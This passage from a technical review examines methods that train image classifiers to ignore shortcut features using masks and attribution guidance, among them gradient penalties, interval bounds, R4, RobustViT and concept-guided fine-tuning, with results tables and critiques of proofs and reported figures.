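−log *p*(*x*) + α · max −log *p*(*x* + *A* ⊙ ξ), over all ξ with |ξᵢ| ≤ ε,

where *p* is the probability of the correct label, ξ is a change to the pixels, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so that only pixels marked in the irrelevance mask *A* change. The number ε limits how far any pixel can move, and α sets the weight of the added term.

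In the sigmoid example, with *s* = 1 and f as the probability of the correct label, setting ε = 1 allows changes that include *s* = 0, where the loss is 5.0. Steepening the curve to slope 20 raises this loss to 10.0, so the network can no longer evade the penalty by steepening. But if ε = 0.3, *s* never falls below 0.7, the worst loss is 0.13, and steepening lowers it to 0.02. The range of allowed changes therefore has to include the values of *s* where the output changes sharply. A range that is too wide also hurts performance. On the harder Decoy MNIST, one version of the method averaged 19.1% with ε = 0.1, 74.6% with ε = 2, and 57.0% with ε = 5.

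Finding the worst change exactly is impractical for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The simplest replaces the maximum with an average over random noise. Another, an adversarial search, took seven steps per image, each moving the marked pixels in the direction that raises the loss and bringing them back if they left the allowed range. The search can miss the worst change, and training then underestimates how much changing the marked pixels can raise the loss.

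Interval bounds instead overestimate how much the marked pixels can change the output. Each marked pixel value *x* becomes the interval from *x* − ε to *x* + ε, and each layer computes intervals that are certain to contain every possible output. The final loss combines the lower bound on the correct class's logit with the upper bounds on the other logits. If this loss is low, the classification loss stays low under any change of up to ε to each marked pixel.

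However, the intervals are usually too wide. Suppose two units both output the same value *s*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and returns the range from −1 to 1. This extra width accumulates from layer to layer.

For Gaussian processes, Heo and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much the output can change with the shortcut. The bound depends on the distance along the shortcut from each possible input to the nearest input on which the trained function has a low loss. They call the greatest such distance coverage, and the bound shrinks as it does. Training on altered pixels can reduce this distance without smoothing the function, whereas the gradient penalty works only by making the function smoother.

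### Many irrelevant pixels

The approach is less effective when the shortcut covers many pixels. Heo and colleagues show why with a linear model that has *D* irrelevant inputs, each equal to the label, and one core input equal to the label plus noise of variance 1/*K*. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to the irrelevant inputs, the best weights are 1/(*D* + *K*) for each irrelevant input and *K*/(*D* + *K*) for the core input. With *K* = 10 and one irrelevant input, the shortcut gets 9% of the total weight. With 400 irrelevant inputs, it gets 98%, because averaging over many pixels cancels the noise. The derivation covers only random noise. An adversarial search could move all the pixels together, but the worst change is harder to find when there are so many.

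A gradient penalty does not have this problem with the number of pixels, so Heo and colleagues added the 2017 loss to their own. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The plant test images had their backgrounds replaced with an average colour.

| Training loss | Harder Decoy MNIST | Plants | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| 2017 loss | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
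| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial search plus 2017 loss | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds plus 2017 loss | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Combining the 2017 loss with interval bounds almost solved the harder Decoy MNIST, although neither came close alone. The gradients on the training images suggest a reason. With the 2017 loss, the typical gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023, which was 26% of the gradient on the digit half. With interval bounds, the gradient on the decoy was 6.7, but this was 5% of the gradient on the digit. The network trained with the 2017 loss therefore had a far smaller penalty but depended more on the decoy relative to the digit. The 2017 loss had shrunk both gradients, while interval bounds had increased the gradient on the digit without fully suppressing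 the one on the decoy. The combined method kept both the decoy gradient and its ratio to the digit gradient low.

The gains on ISIC were smaller, and Heo and colleagues also tested how much the networks still used the patch. They painted over the patch in benign photographs with a colour that resembled skin. This reduced accuracy on these photographs from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with the adversarial search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. The two networks had almost the same worst-group accuracy, which did not reflect this difference in how much they used the patch. The results varied by about 17 points between runs, and the test did not include figures for ordinary training or the 2017 loss. Still, the 37-point drop shows that a network can withstand the changes that a search finds in training and still rely heavily on the patch.

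On ISIC, training with the adversarial search took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training. Training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, close to the 2.3 times for the 2017 loss. The combinations took 7.0 times as long with the adversarial search and 3.5 times as long with interval bounds.

### Penalising the worst gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues returned to the gradient and tried to make it small throughout a region. They started from the earlier finding that gradient maps are fragile. A barely visible change to an image can reverse its importance scores without changing the prediction. They define fragility as the largest difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient at any point within distance ε of it. If the fragility is zero, the network is linear in that region and the gradient describes it exactly, but a large fragility means that the gradient at the image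 is a poor guide to the network's behavior nearby. In the sigmoid example, the gradient is 0.07 at *s* = 1 but 2.5 at *s* = 0.5.

Their method is called R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its stated loss is

L = −log *p* + λ · max ‖*A* ⊙ ∇f(*x* + *A* ⊙ ξ)‖₂, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε.

The 2017 loss evaluates the gradient on the marked pixels at the training image, while R4 evaluates it at the point in the region where it is largest. With ε = 0.5, the penalty in the sigmoid example is 2.5 at slope 10 and 5 at slope 20, so steepening the curve now increases the penalty. With ε = 0.3, the same change in slope lowers the penalty from 1.05 to 0.35, so the region must also be wide enough to reach the step.

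The theoretical case for R4 rests on a Taylor expansion. If Δ is a change to the marked pixels, then

f(*x* + Δ) ≈ f(*x*) + ∇f(*x*) · Δ + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ,

where *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The 2017 loss makes the first-order term small, but the second-order term describes how the gradient itself changes along the way, and nothing in the 2017 loss limits it except weight decay. Ghitu and colleagues argue that if the gradient on the marked pixels is at most *g* everywhere in the region, the output can change by at most *g*ε(1 + ε/2).

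One step of this proof relies on the claim that a bound on the gradient "trivially" bounds the Hessian, which is false in general. The function sin(100*s*)/100, for example, never has a slope above 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. The expansion also suits the ReLU networks in the paper's experiments poorly, because the slope of a ReLU network changes in jumps. The conclusion still follows from a simpler argument. The change in output along a straight line is the integral of the slope along it, so if the slope never exceeds *g* and the line is at most ε long, the output changes by at most *g*ε. This bound is tighter than the published one and doesn't need the Hessian.

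An appendix also uses a linear model with *k* irrelevant inputs to argue that R4 restrains the weights on those inputs better than interval training does. Its bound for interval training contains an extra factor of √*k*, which comes from moving one input at a time. If all *k* inputs can move together within distance ε, the largest change in the output is exactly ε times the norm of their weights, and R4 penalizes that same norm. The two methods therefore restrain the same quantity in a linear model, so any advantage of R4 must come from nonlinear functions or better approximations.

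### Three ways to approximate the maximum

Like Heo and colleagues, Ghitu and colleagues can only estimate the worst case, and they offer a sampled, an adversarial and a certified version.

The sampled version draws *k* random changes to the marked pixels, computes the gradient after each, and keeps the largest result. It is easy to run in parallel, but random draws will nearly always miss the true maximum.

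The adversarial version uses the same kind of step-by-step search as before, but looks for the change that most alters the gradient instead of the one that most raises the loss. Like the earlier search, it can underestimate the maximum but not overestimate it. Ghitu and colleagues warn that large networks may learn to withstand only the particular search used in training.

The certified version uses interval arithmetic in a forward pass to bound the value of every unit, then in a backward pass to bound every derivative. This gives a lower and an upper limit for the gradient at each pixel, and the method penalizes the distance from the actual gradient to the further limit. That distance is never smaller than the true maximum change in the gradient, so a low value guarantees that the gradient changes little when the input changes by up to ε. If *T* is the time for one forward and one backward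 pass, the penalty takes *kT* per image in the sampled version, 2*kT* in the adversarial version and 2*T* in the certified version. Interval operations can make each pass of the certified version up to four times slower.

The formula above penalises the size of the gradient, but all three algorithms instead measure how much the gradient differs from its value at the training image. A function such as f(*s*) = 5*s* depends strongly on the shortcut, but its gradient is 5 everywhere, so the algorithms would return zero.

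Adding the 2017 penalty would close this gap, because the gradient anywhere in the region is at most the gradient at the image plus the largest change. Ghitu and colleagues motivate R4 as reducing both quantities. But they also present it as a method with only one added term, and they don't explain in the main text or appendices how the algorithms combine the two. Their version for text classification uses the gradient itself, not its change. Anyone reimplementing the method for images would first have to decide how to handle the two quantities.

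### Accuracy with R4

Ghitu and colleagues compared R4 with the earlier losses on the original Decoy MNIST, whose images have a small square in one corner, and on the ISIC and plant photographs. One of those losses applies the 2017 penalty to a smoothed gradient, averaged over several noisy copies of the image.

| Training loss | Decoy MNIST, worst group | ISIC, average | ISIC, worst group | Plants, worst group |
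|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 22.4% | 82.0% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| 2017 loss | 85.4% | 72.5% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| 2017 loss, smoothed gradient | 85.3% | 86.2% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
| Interval bounds plus 2017 loss | 88.1% | 83.3% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| R4, sampled | 88.9% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5% | 85.7% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| R4, certified | 94.7% | 85.4% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

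On ISIC, the 2017 loss raised the worst group's score by 11 points but lowered the average by almost 10. The sampled version of R4 raised the worst group's score by 26 points and the average by 5. Smoothing the gradient restored the average but did little for the worst group, so a more stable map was not enough by itself.

The best version of R4 differs between datasets, so picking it after seeing the test results overstates the method's performance. The sampled version, the crudest approximation of the three, did best on ISIC, but its worst-group accuracy on the plant images had a standard deviation of 29 points. The certified version was more consistent and did best on Decoy DERM, a set of skin images with a coloured patch in one corner. Its worst-group accuracy there was 78.1%, compared with 68.3% for the 2017 loss and 48.4% for ordinary training.

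Salient ImageNet tests larger networks. It marks core and irrelevant regions in ordinary photographs, and Ghitu and colleagues used it to fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-18 on six classes. The measure is relative core sensitivity, which compares accuracy after adding noise to the irrelevant region, *a*, with accuracy after adding noise to the core region, *b*:

100 · (*a* − *b*) / (2 · min(*m*, 1 − *m*)), with *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2.

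If *a* is 95% and *b* is 85%, the score is 50. The best possible score is 100, and a score of 0 means that noise is equally harmful in both regions.

| Training loss | Accuracy | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 99.1% | 48.5 |
| 2017 loss | 95.5% | 51.6 |
| 2017 loss, smoothed gradient | 96.4% | 53.4 |
| R4, sampled | 98.2% | 62.4 |
| R4, adversarial | 99.1% | 68.5 |

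The adversarial version kept the accuracy of ordinary training and raised the score by 20 points. In earlier experiments by Heo and colleagues, also with six classes, the adversarial search plus the 2017 loss raised the score by 17 points, from 47.9 to 65.0, but lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 94.6%. Noise is a convenient test, but it is close to what these methods train for. A network can withstand noise in the background and still change its answer when the background is replaced, so these scores are weaker evidence than worst-group accuracy.

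### Insensitivity to core features

Ghitu and colleagues also checked whether each loss suppressed the marked pixels while still letting the network learn from the others. They used interval bounds to measure how much the gradient could vary when pixels change, separately for the marked pixels and the rest.

| Training loss | Decoy MNIST, marked | Decoy MNIST, other | ISIC, marked | ISIC, other |
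|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 497 | 332 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 2017 loss | 4.4 | 7.7 | 0.0017 | 0.002 |
| R4, sampled | 2.1 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| R4, certified | 0.9 | 39.4 | 0.90 | 1.07 |

On ISIC, the 2017 loss reduced the variation by a factor of more than 200 on the patch and by about as much everywhere else. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch and learned poorly from both. The network appears to have lowered the penalty by responding less to changes anywhere in the image.

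The accuracy figures are stronger evidence for this reading than the gradients are, since the gradients of a linear network that relied heavily on the lesion would also not vary. Heo and colleagues had seen the same pattern in accuracy by group. With the 2017 loss, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 67.1% on benign lesions without a patch but fell from 79.6% to 63.2% on malignant lesions. With the adversarial search added, the accuracies were 69.6% and 70.4%, respectively.

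The table supports R4 more strongly on Decoy MNIST than on ISIC. On Decoy MNIST, the certified version left the gradient 42 times more variable on the other pixels than on the square, which is the selective effect the method is meant to have. On ISIC, the ratio of marked to other pixels was 0.84 for both the certified version and the 2017 loss. The evidence for R4 on ISIC is therefore its accuracy, since the table doesn't show that it suppressed the patch more selectively.

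### Few or faulty masks

In ISIC, only the benign images with a patch have masks, and these are less than half of the dataset, so a useful method has to work when masks are missing. On Decoy MNIST, the certified version of R4 kept its worst-group accuracy as Ghitu and colleagues removed masks, and collapsed only when none were left. The 2017 loss and interval training deteriorated quickly, and the other two versions of R4 were between these and the certified version. When they removed images together with their masks, the certified version lost less than 10 points on both Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM.

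Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay as masks became scarcer. This put the older losses at a disadvantage, because they depend on weight decay and the certified version used none. The result therefore shows that the certified version can work without weight decay, but it shows less clearly which method makes better use of a few masks.

Faulty masks did more harm than missing ones. Ghitu and colleagues moved masks far from the shortcut, shifted them slightly, shrank them or enlarged them. Enlarging them harmed R4 most, because the penalty then also suppressed core features. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large. Shrinking had little effect. They advise making masks accurate before drawing more of them.

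Shrinking the masks did surprisingly little harm, given that any uncovered pixel of a uniform square reveals its shade. The correct masks on other images may have compensated for the shrunken ones. *Inference Dynamics* found the opposite order on Waterbirds, where masks that left background uncovered did more harm than masks that extended into the bird. A background contains many separate clues, whereas a small square contains only one, so it would be unwise to apply the advice about tight masks to every shortcut.

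Ghitu and colleagues repeated the test for the 2017 loss and interval training on Decoy MNIST. Accuracy fell at almost the same rate for every type of mask fault. They attribute this to both methods' reliance on weight decay, which does not depend on where the mask is. A stronger penalty makes the network follow the mask more closely, even where the mask is wrong. Both methods did worse than certified R4 when masks were shrunken, shifted or misplaced, and slightly better when masks were too large.

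### Limits of scale

The strongest guarantees are available only for small networks. Heo and colleagues recommend interval training for networks of fewer than four layers, because the intervals become too wide in larger ones. Ghitu and colleagues left the certified version out of their ResNet-18 experiments for the same reason. The certified version's 94.7% on Decoy MNIST came from a network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

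When Ghitu and colleagues added layers to the networks trained on Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM, the accuracy of the certified version dropped rapidly, though its gradients on the marked pixels stayed almost constant. The deeper networks were certified as insensitive to the shortcut but had not learned the core feature well enough to replace it. The researchers suggest retuning the method for each architecture or loosening the guarantee during training. The sampled and adversarial versions lost less accuracy with depth, and in some cases their worst-group accuracy was 40 points higher than that of the 2017 loss and interval training. They are the practical choice for a network of ordinary size, but their penalties can be low simply because the search missed the worst point.

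Even a perfect certificate would cover only changes of up to ε in the marked pixels. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) tested vision models on images with several shortcuts and found that methods that reduce reliance on one can increase reliance on another. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and place the responsibility on whoever identifies the shortcuts and draws the masks. On ISIC, where the patched photographs also show the lesion at a smaller scale, a network that can no longer use the patch could use the scale instead, and a mask over the patch would not reveal this.

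## Fine-tuning trained models with automatically drawn masks

R4's strongest guarantees hold only for networks with a few layers. The image classifiers that people download and adapt are much larger, and few laboratories could afford to retrain them with a guidance loss. But fine-tuning such a network for a few thousand steps takes little compute, and it takes little human work if a program draws the masks.

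### RobustViT

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned vision transformers with automatically drawn masks. A vision transformer divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each patch as a token. In every layer, attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. An extra token gathers information from the patches, and the model uses its final state to predict the class.

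Their method, RobustViT, builds its attribution map from the attention weights. In each layer, it multiplies the weights by the derivative of the class's logit with respect to them, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the layer's parallel attention heads to get a matrix *Ā*. The method starts with *R* as the identity matrix and updates *R* ← *R* + *ĀR* layer by layer. The row of *R* that belongs to the extra token then contains one score per patch.

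If *r* is this map and *p*_top is the probability of whichever class the network currently ranks highest, the loss is

L = 0.8 · (2 · mean[(*A* ⊙ *r*)²] + 0.3 · mean[(*M* ⊙ *r* − 1)²]) + 0.2 · (−log *p*_top).

The first term lowers attribution on the background and the second raises it on the object. Chefer and colleagues gave the object term a small weight because it pushes the score of every patch of the object toward 1, which could stop the network from concentrating on the most informative parts. The last term increases the network's confidence in its own prediction, so the loss needs no class labels.

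Fine-tuning ran for 50 epochs on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes (half of all the classes). Some runs used hand-drawn masks, and others used masks from TokenCut, which finds the main object from the features of a transformer trained without labels. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for seven transformers.

| Test set | Hand-drawn masks | TokenCut masks |
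|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-v2, a newer test set of the same kind | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that standard classifiers get wrong | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet, objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R, art and sculptures | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The gains are largest on real photographs with unusual settings and smallest on sketches, which often have no background to mislead the network. Less reliance on backgrounds would produce this pattern. But the test sets differ from ImageNet in many ways, so the gains don't show which features the network stopped using. Tests on Waterbirds or on images with a planted patch would show this.

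Better ordinary training can improve results about as much as guidance does. Guidance with hand-drawn masks raised the base-size transformer ViT-B from 16.0% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A. The same architecture trained with a different data augmentation and regularisation recipe scored 23.9% without guidance. Guidance then raised that network to 31.3%, so the two improvements at least partly add up.

The results also varied by class, which the averages don't show. Chefer and colleagues found that classes with small objects often improved, while classes whose objects lie in the background or depend on context often got worse. On ImageNet-A, the pool table class had the largest drop, because the fine-tuned network tended to classify the image as whatever stood in front of the table. Some other drops came from confusing near-synonyms, such as "breastplate" and "cuirass".

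As baselines, Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks with the 2017 loss and with GradMask, which raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A to only 18.9% and 17.5%, respectively. They struggled to find settings that lowered the guidance loss without damaging classification, and had to search again for each network. They note that input gradients are less stable in transformers than in convolutional networks. The older penalties are therefore hard to use on these networks, and these scores may not be the best they can produce.

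### Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning

In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) kept this general design but replaced the mask of the whole object with a mask of its recognisable parts. They reason that a bird's beak and wings are better evidence than its silhouette.

The language model GPT-4o-mini first lists visible attributes for each class. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, then searches for them in 30 images of the class. The method drops any attribute that appears in fewer than 15% of these images. A second filter, which requires the outlines to overlap sufficiently with the object, removed no further attributes. This left 1,852 attributes for 500 classes, or 3.7 per class. On average, an attribute appeared in 29% of images. If that figure refers to the filtered list, a typical image contains about one outlined attribute.

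For each training image, the object mask *M* is the union of the outlines that GroundedSAM finds. AttnLRP supplies the attribution map *r*, with one score between 0 and 1 for each patch. If *M* covers *m* of the *n* patches, the two guidance terms are

L_in = −(1/*m*) Σ log *r*ᵢ, over the patches inside *M*,

L_out = −(1/(*n* − *m*)) Σ log(1 − *r*ᵢ), over the patches outside *M*,

and the full loss is

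L = 0.8 · (0.5 · L_in + 1.2 · L_out) + 0.2 · (−log *p*_top).

This loss is a version of the balanced cross-entropy that Liang and colleagues tested on birds. Dividing each term by the size of its own region matters when the mask is small. If a part covers 10 of 196 patches, each patch inside it has a weight of 0.5/10 = 0.05 and each patch outside has a weight of 1.2/186 = 0.0065, about an eighth as much. In RobustViT, both averages run over all the patches, so an inside patch has only about a seventh of the weight of an outside one. The newer loss can therefore guide a network towards a small part, but a small mask in the wrong place will also have a strong effect.

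Elisha and colleagues describe the last term as a consistency term that holds the network to its original predictions. The formula instead uses the class the network currently ranks highest, as in RobustViT. If fine-tuning changes the network's answer for an image, the term then reinforces the new answer, even if it is wrong. Storing the original answers before fine-tuning would match the description more closely.

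### Results and doubts about the figures

The training set again had 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned three transformers (ViT-B, DINOv2 and DeiT-III) and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-V2. They report these average changes in percentage points.

| Test set | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | +0.38 | +0.35 |
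| ImageNet-v2 | +0.48 | +0.08 |
| ImageNet-A | +7.31 | +7.98 |
| ObjectNet | +6.06 | +6.49 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.38 | +0.83 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the method improves accuracy on unusual photographs without lowering it on ordinary ones. Accuracy also improves on classes left out of fine-tuning, which would mean the network learned something general about where to find evidence. RobustViT showed a similar pattern across classes on the shifted test sets.

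However, the accuracies behind these averages have problems. All 24 of the table's accuracies for ConvNeXt-V2 before fine-tuning match those that Chefer and colleagues published in 2022 for a different network, the transformer with the alternative training recipe, in every digit they printed. DINOv2's accuracies before fine-tuning are 1.19 to 1.26 points lower than ConvNeXt-V2's in 23 of 24 cases, although the accuracies range from 21% to 97%. Two separately trained networks would not differ by such a constant amount. For ViT-B, the new method's results on the fine-tuned classes match RobustViT's 2022 results on five test sets.

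The paper's figures are also inconsistent with each other. Before fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-V2 scores 86.5% on ImageNet in the main results but 83.8% and 85.0% on the two halves of the classes, although the overall score should lie between the two. After fine-tuning, ViT-B scores 54.3% on ObjectNet in the main results but 43.5% and 41.0% on the two halves. The cause is unclear. Until someone reruns the released code, the average gains of 7 to 8 points on ImageNet-A and 6 on ObjectNet are weak evidence, and RobustViT's results are better evidence of what this kind of fine-tuning achieves.

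The same caution applies to the comparison with other methods. One baseline, RRDA (Santos and Zanchettin, 2023), uses attribution maps to guide data augmentation. It changes the training images and adds no penalty on the map. The next table gives accuracy on SI-Score's rotation test, which shows objects at controlled angles.

| Method | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DeiT-III | ConvNeXt-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
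| No fine-tuning | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| GradMask | 42.2% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| 2017 loss | 44.8% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 46.0% |
| RRDA | 50.7% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| RobustViT, hand-drawn masks | 51.7% | 49.6% | 49.7% | – |
| Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning | 52.2% | 51.9% | 51.6% | 51.6% |

RRDA beat the two gradient penalties by 3.9 to 8.6 points, depending on the network, and came within 1.6 points of the new method. On SI-Score's location and size tests, RRDA and the new method differed by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and RRDA was slightly better on ordinary ImageNet images for two of the four networks. If these figures hold up, most of the benefit is available without a guidance loss.

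### The role of each term

Both papers removed one term of the loss at a time and fine-tuned ViT-B again. Their results appear side by side here.

| Loss | ImageNet, RobustViT | ImageNet, concept-guided | ImageNet-A, RobustViT | ImageNet-A, concept-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 81.5% | 81.53% | 16.0% | 16.09% |
| Full loss | 80.3% | 82.57% | 24.1% | 24.11% |
| Without the confidence or consistency term | 77.8% | 79.82% | 17.9% | 17.96% |
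| Without the outside term | 81.5% | 82.50% | 19.1% | 19.14% |
| Without the inside term | 80.2% | 81.26% | 24.1% | 24.10% |
| True labels in place of the network's own answers | 81.7% | 82.61% | 21.5% | 21.35% |

The ImageNet-A columns are almost identical even though the methods use different masks, maps and formulas, so the newer column does not count as a second confirmation.

Both sets of results show that the last term is essential for ViT-B. Without it, the concept-guided network's accuracy falls from 82.6% to 79.8% on ImageNet and from 24.1% to 18.0% on ImageNet-A. A network can make its map resemble the mask by changing features that classification needs, and only this term discourages such changes. The term matters less for DeiT-B. When Chefer and colleagues removed it, ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.0%, and ImageNet-A accuracy fell by less than two points.

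Suppressing attribution on the background accounts for most of the gain on ImageNet-A, while raising it on the object adds nothing there. The object term does help on ImageNet-R, where removing it lowers RobustViT's accuracy from 36.3% to 34.3%, close to the original network's 33.8%. This fits the test sets, since many of the artworks in ImageNet-R have a plain background but show the object with unfamiliar textures.

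To compare part masks with whole-object masks, Elisha and colleagues trained with the same loss and changed only the mask. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B scored 26.1% with part masks and 24.1% with whole-object masks. On ordinary ImageNet images, it scored 82.6% with part masks, about a point above the original network, and 80.3% with whole-object masks, about a point below it. DINOv2 showed similar differences. However, the concept-guided ViT-B that scored 26.1% here scored 24.1% in the tests of the loss terms, a difference as large as the advantage of part masks on ImageNet-A.

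The choice of attribution map made a moderate difference. On ImageNet-A, accuracy was 27.8% with AttnLRP and 25.9% with Grad-CAM. On ImageNet-R, it was 48.5% with AttnLRP and 43.3% with Grad-CAM.

Filtering the list of attributes had a similar effect. ImageNet-A accuracy was 27.9% at the chosen thresholds and 26.0% without a filter. Very strict thresholds left 694 attributes and gave 24.6%. Very loose ones left 2,435 and gave 25.1%, unexpectedly lower than with no filter. Differences of about a point between these variants are therefore hard to interpret.

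### Masks from descriptions of each class

ImageNet classes are everyday objects that a language model can describe. Elisha and colleagues expect the model's lists to be imprecise or incomplete in specialised fields such as medicine, where they recommend lists from experts. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which an expert writes a short description of each class and a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, applies it to individual images.

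The method starts with the training images that the network classifies most confidently. Koebler and colleagues assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features and therefore produce confident answers. On a set of knee X-rays, 56% of the images chosen this way contained the shortcut, compared with 25% of images chosen at random.

For each selected image, the method computes an attribution map and divides the image into seven regions around areas of concentrated positive attribution. GPT-4o receives the image, the regions and the class description, and explains what each region covers and whether it is relevant. A second request converts the explanation into a yes or no for each region. The rejected regions form the irrelevance mask *A* for the 2017 loss. During fine-tuning, each batch combines eight images with masks and 64 ordinary training images, so that the network retains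 the core features it has learned.

Koebler and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 with two medical datasets. In the knee X-rays, an added letter L or R appeared on half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. In a set of ISIC photographs, coloured patches appeared beside half of the benign lesions but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones. In the test images, the shortcut was equally common in both classes.

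| Dataset | Average-group accuracy, before and after | Worst-group accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | 58.8%, 59.5% | 3.0%, 19.1% |
| Skin lesions | 74.0%, 74.9% | 23.0%, 44.6% |

Accuracy on the worst group improved a great deal on both datasets, and average accuracy did not fall. But when the shortcut pointed to the wrong class, the corrected networks still scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and on the knee dataset they were wrong four times out of five.

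Better masks would narrow this gap only slightly. When Koebler and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the model correctly rejected 100% of shortcut regions, up from 87%, but the gain in worst-group accuracy rose only from 16 to 20 points. The remaining errors must come from the loss, the fine-tuning or the network's limited ability to recognise arthritis. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which recognised only 42% of the shortcut regions, the gain was nine points.

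The gain also depended on how the image was divided. Koebler and colleagues also tried the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose program that outlines objects without information about the task. The verdicts were as accurate as before, but the gain fell from 16 points to 11 because SAM often put the letter and part of the knee in one segment. Rejecting that segment penalises the core feature, while accepting it leaves the shortcut unpenalised.

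### Classify first, then align

Other methods obtain the whole map from text prompts. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) gave the prompt "digit" and a list of background terms to WeCLIP+, a segmentation system built on the vision-language model CLIP. They then trained a small network so that its class activation map matched the map WeCLIP+ produced. They scaled each map to sum to 1 and penalized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions.

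On Decoy MNIST, this method scored 96.2%, slightly below the 99.0% that Rieger and colleagues measured for the 2017 loss with exact masks. On the coloured digits, it scored 64.9%, more than twice CDEP's 31.0%. A plain object mask cannot separate colour from shape, so Yang and colleagues reduced the digit masks to a thin band along the outline. The band still contains colour, but it draws the network's attention to edges, which define the shape. Designing the mask this way requires knowing that colour is the shortcut.

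That method trained the network on attention maps alone for the first 11 to 13 of 30 passes, then added the classification loss. In *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, Yang (2026) instead trained the network on the classification loss alone, then restarted training with a new learning rate and added the guidance loss. A comparison of worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, shows how much the order matters.

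| Training order | Waterbirds-95 | Waterbirds-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 71.2% | 40.3% |
| Align, then classify | 67.6% | 44.6% |
| Both from the start | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Classify, then align | 87.1% | 84.8% |

On Waterbirds-95, applying the guidance loss from the start of training was worse than not using it, but applying it after a period of ordinary classification training added 16 points. Yang suggests that the classification phase gives the network a stable set of features, which the guidance loss can then move away from the background. Before the network can recognise birds, its attribution maps have little to do with them, so aligning the maps may mainly teach the network to produce activity in the right place. This is encouraging for fine-tuning in general, because a downloaded network has already completed the classification phase.

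The 84.8% is far above the accuracies of roughly 56% to 61% that the Energy loss reached on the unfamiliar groups with 48 boxes. But Yang had maps for every training image and chose the settings by comparing 50 trials on validation images that include the unfamiliar groups.

Yang also separated the effect of the maps from that of the training procedure. An earlier method by Petryk and colleagues had penalised input gradients using maps from CLIP. On Waterbirds-100, that penalty with the new maps gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.9%, no better than ordinary training. The new loss and schedule with the old maps gave 76.2% or 72.6%, depending on the version of CLIP. Most of the improvement on Waterbirds-100 therefore came from the loss and schedule. On a set of food photographs with five cuts of meat, the old maps gave about 52% and the new ones 60.9%, so the quality of the maps mattered more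 there.

### Harm from poor masks

RobustViT's TokenCut masks were as useful as hand-drawn ones, probably because most ImageNet photographs show one prominent object. Other automatic masks can make classifiers worse. Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on eight datasets, four of everyday photographs and four of animal photographs taken by automatic cameras, and varied only the mask. The table gives averages of the eight accuracies they report.

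| Source of the mask | Average accuracy | Datasets with lower accuracy than without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 82.8% | – |
| SAM | 82.1% | 6 of 8 |
| Brightness of each pixel | 82.4% | 4 of 8 |
| Learned along with the classifier | 84.2% | 2 of 8 |

Hong and colleagues write that the SAM masks improved performance, but accuracy fell on six of the eight datasets, by up to 2.9 points. A mask that copied the brightness of each pixel, without identifying any objects, gave higher accuracy than SAM on six of the eight. SAM segments an image without information about which object the label refers to, and Hong and colleagues found that its masks could be fragmented, nearly empty or centred on the surroundings. The differences are small and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs, so the results suggest only that a mask generated without information about the task may be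 worse than no mask.

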